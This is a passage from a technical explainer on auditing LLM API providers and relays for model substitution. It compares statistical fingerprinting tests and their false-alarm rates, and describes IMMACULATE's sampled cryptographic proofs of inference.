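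To measure false alarms, Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two kinds of GPU. The rank-based test wrongly rejected the model in 6 to 9 percent of trials and the MMD test in 8 to 14 percent, while the target was 5 percent. With 500 trials per comparison, chance could explain a rate of 6 percent but is unlikely to explain 9 or 14 percent. Hardware differences can therefore cause extra false alarms even on a tester's own machines.

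### Distributional fingerprint auditing

A local copy isn't available if the developer keeps the weights private. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Their method, distributional fingerprint auditing, needs only text from the relay and from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service.

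The method relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, they pick some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are depends on the model. The method uses five such prompts, which ask for choices among options such as letters, numbers or colors. The tester sends each prompt to the trusted service 1,000 times and stores the answer counts as the model's fingerprint, then sends each prompt to the relay 50 times.

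For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of answers and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services behave the same. The method combines the five p-values with two formulas:

T = the average of tan(π(0.5 − pⱼ)), and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

A small p-value produces a very large tangent term, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, and the test rejects at the 5 percent level.

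Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. The hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, still gave an average p-value of about 0.005. In a closer analysis of four models, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time. Because this rate covers 15 substitutions for every honest case, the test could have raised false alarms in up to 8 percent of honest cases. Auditing one of these four models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

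The substitutes were all different models, so this rate doesn't apply to quantized copies of the correct model. Repeating five odd questions 50 times each is also conspicuous, so a dishonest relay could recognize them and forward them to the real model. Zhu and colleagues' test is harder to spot because it uses ordinary questions and sends each one only once, though they have not tried it on a provider that knows the method.

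The three tests differ mainly in what the tester needs and what they detect:

| | Model equality testing | Rank-based test | Fingerprint auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the reference | Text | Weights and probabilities | Text |
| Requests to the service | 250 | 100 | 250, after 5,000 to the reference |
| Detection | Median 77% for quantized and watermarked models | Averages of 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies | Over 99.5% correct for whole-model swaps |
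| False alarms | 5% target, 8 to 14% across GPUs | 5% target, 6 to 9% across GPUs | 5% target |

### Does a rejection mean a different model?

All three tests can reject a service that runs the right model. Miao and colleagues showed this by changing only the configuration around four models. They tried 26 changes to system prompts (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), sampling settings and output limits, and repeated each audit 100 times.

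Even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, caused rejections. No minor change led the test to reject Claude Sonnet 5.5 more than 31 percent of the time, but some often led it to reject the other three models. Instructions from the relay to answer in a certain style or format led the test to reject DeepSeek Flash at least 99 percent of the time. Larger changes, such as a persona or a preference for the last option, always led to rejection for GPT-6 Sol, but some never did for Claude and DeepSeek.

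Formatting can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test rejected a Mistral model on one service every time, while the rank-based test rejected it 19 percent of the time. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the MMD test's rejection rate to 21 percent.

Whether a configuration change is harmless depends on the conformance claim. A customer who requests temperature 1 and gets 0.7 is not receiving the requested service, even if the model is the right one, so the rejection is correct when the claim covers the whole service. The rejection is weak evidence that the provider has secretly swapped the model, because the text alone doesn't reveal the cause. Before accusing a provider, a tester should compare the sampling settings, the prompt template and, if possible, the exact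 tokens that reach the model.

Even honest services differ slightly from the trusted copy because of rounding, batching and the choice of software. With enough replies, a test for exact equality will therefore reject almost any service. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large MMD values between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider.

Testers can reduce this problem by using several accepted deployments as references. Gao and colleagues used two in their survey of Llama services, flagging a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. But this rule still tests for an exact match with one of the references, and an honest provider's service may match neither.

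A reference range uses the noise floor as the tolerance. The tester measures the distance from one main copy to each of a set of accepted deployments, which together cover every engine, GPU and configuration the claim allows. A service fails only if it is farther from the main copy than all of them. For example, if the accepted deployments have MMDs of 0.001 to 0.006, a service at 0.004 passes and one at 0.03 fails.

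Keeping false alarms rare takes more than a few deployments. As in conformal prediction, an honest service from the same population as n accepted deployments has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being farther from the trusted copy than all of them. The false-alarm rate is therefore 20 percent with four deployments and 5 percent with 19. A wide range of accepted distances can also include some quantized models, so the tester should check whether the test still detects known 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

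### Asking the server for evidence

A provider can also supply evidence about its computation by running the model in a protected part of the GPU that certifies which program is running. According to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), this slows the model by about 20 percent and works only on certain Nvidia hardware. The provider can instead supply a cryptographic proof that it carried out the calculation correctly, but proving every reply is far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier.

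IMMACULATE requires proofs for only a random sample of replies:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model. This is a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. For every reply, the server records the logits behind each token and sends the user a commitment to them.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Only after receiving a reply does the auditor ask for a proof.
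4. The server repeats the calculation with a high-precision version of the committed model, using the same tokens as in the original reply. It proves how far the recorded logits are from the high-precision ones.
5. The auditor flags the reply if too many tokens have a large total variation.

Keeping the tokens the same prevents one changed choice from altering the rest of the reply. The method also allows for ordinary rounding, which rarely causes large differences. In tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, total variation exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of tokens in normal 16-bit operation, 1.7 percent with 8-bit arithmetic, and 11 percent when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced it.

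Auditing a single reply detects 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It detects replacement with a smaller model at least 42 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues estimate that the audit would flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest replies. They saw no false alarms in thousands of replies, so they based this estimate on a statistical model of rare events.

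One proposal is to run 3,000 audits a day and reject a provider that gets four or more flags in a day. If the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests, and each audit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting the cheating, the chance of rejection is at least 30 percent a day and almost certain over a month. If it cheats on only 1 percent, the same calculation gives a chance of less than 1 percent over a month. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumptions that a provider cheats to save money, that cheating on fewer than 10 percent of requests isn't worthwhile, and that the provider can't tell auditors from other users.

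Recording the logits reduced the server's throughput by 1 percent or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original reply, which is practical only because so few replies need one. According to the paper's summary, the method works without trusted hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs in a protected part of an Intel processor. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker but would require substantially more computation.

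Unlike the tests that use only text, IMMACULATE can also detect a provider that charges for hidden reasoning tokens the model never produced. But the provider has to cooperate. The proof also covers only the calculation from input tokens to output tokens, so a server with vLLM's original template and parser faults could pass every audit while losing most of its tool calls.
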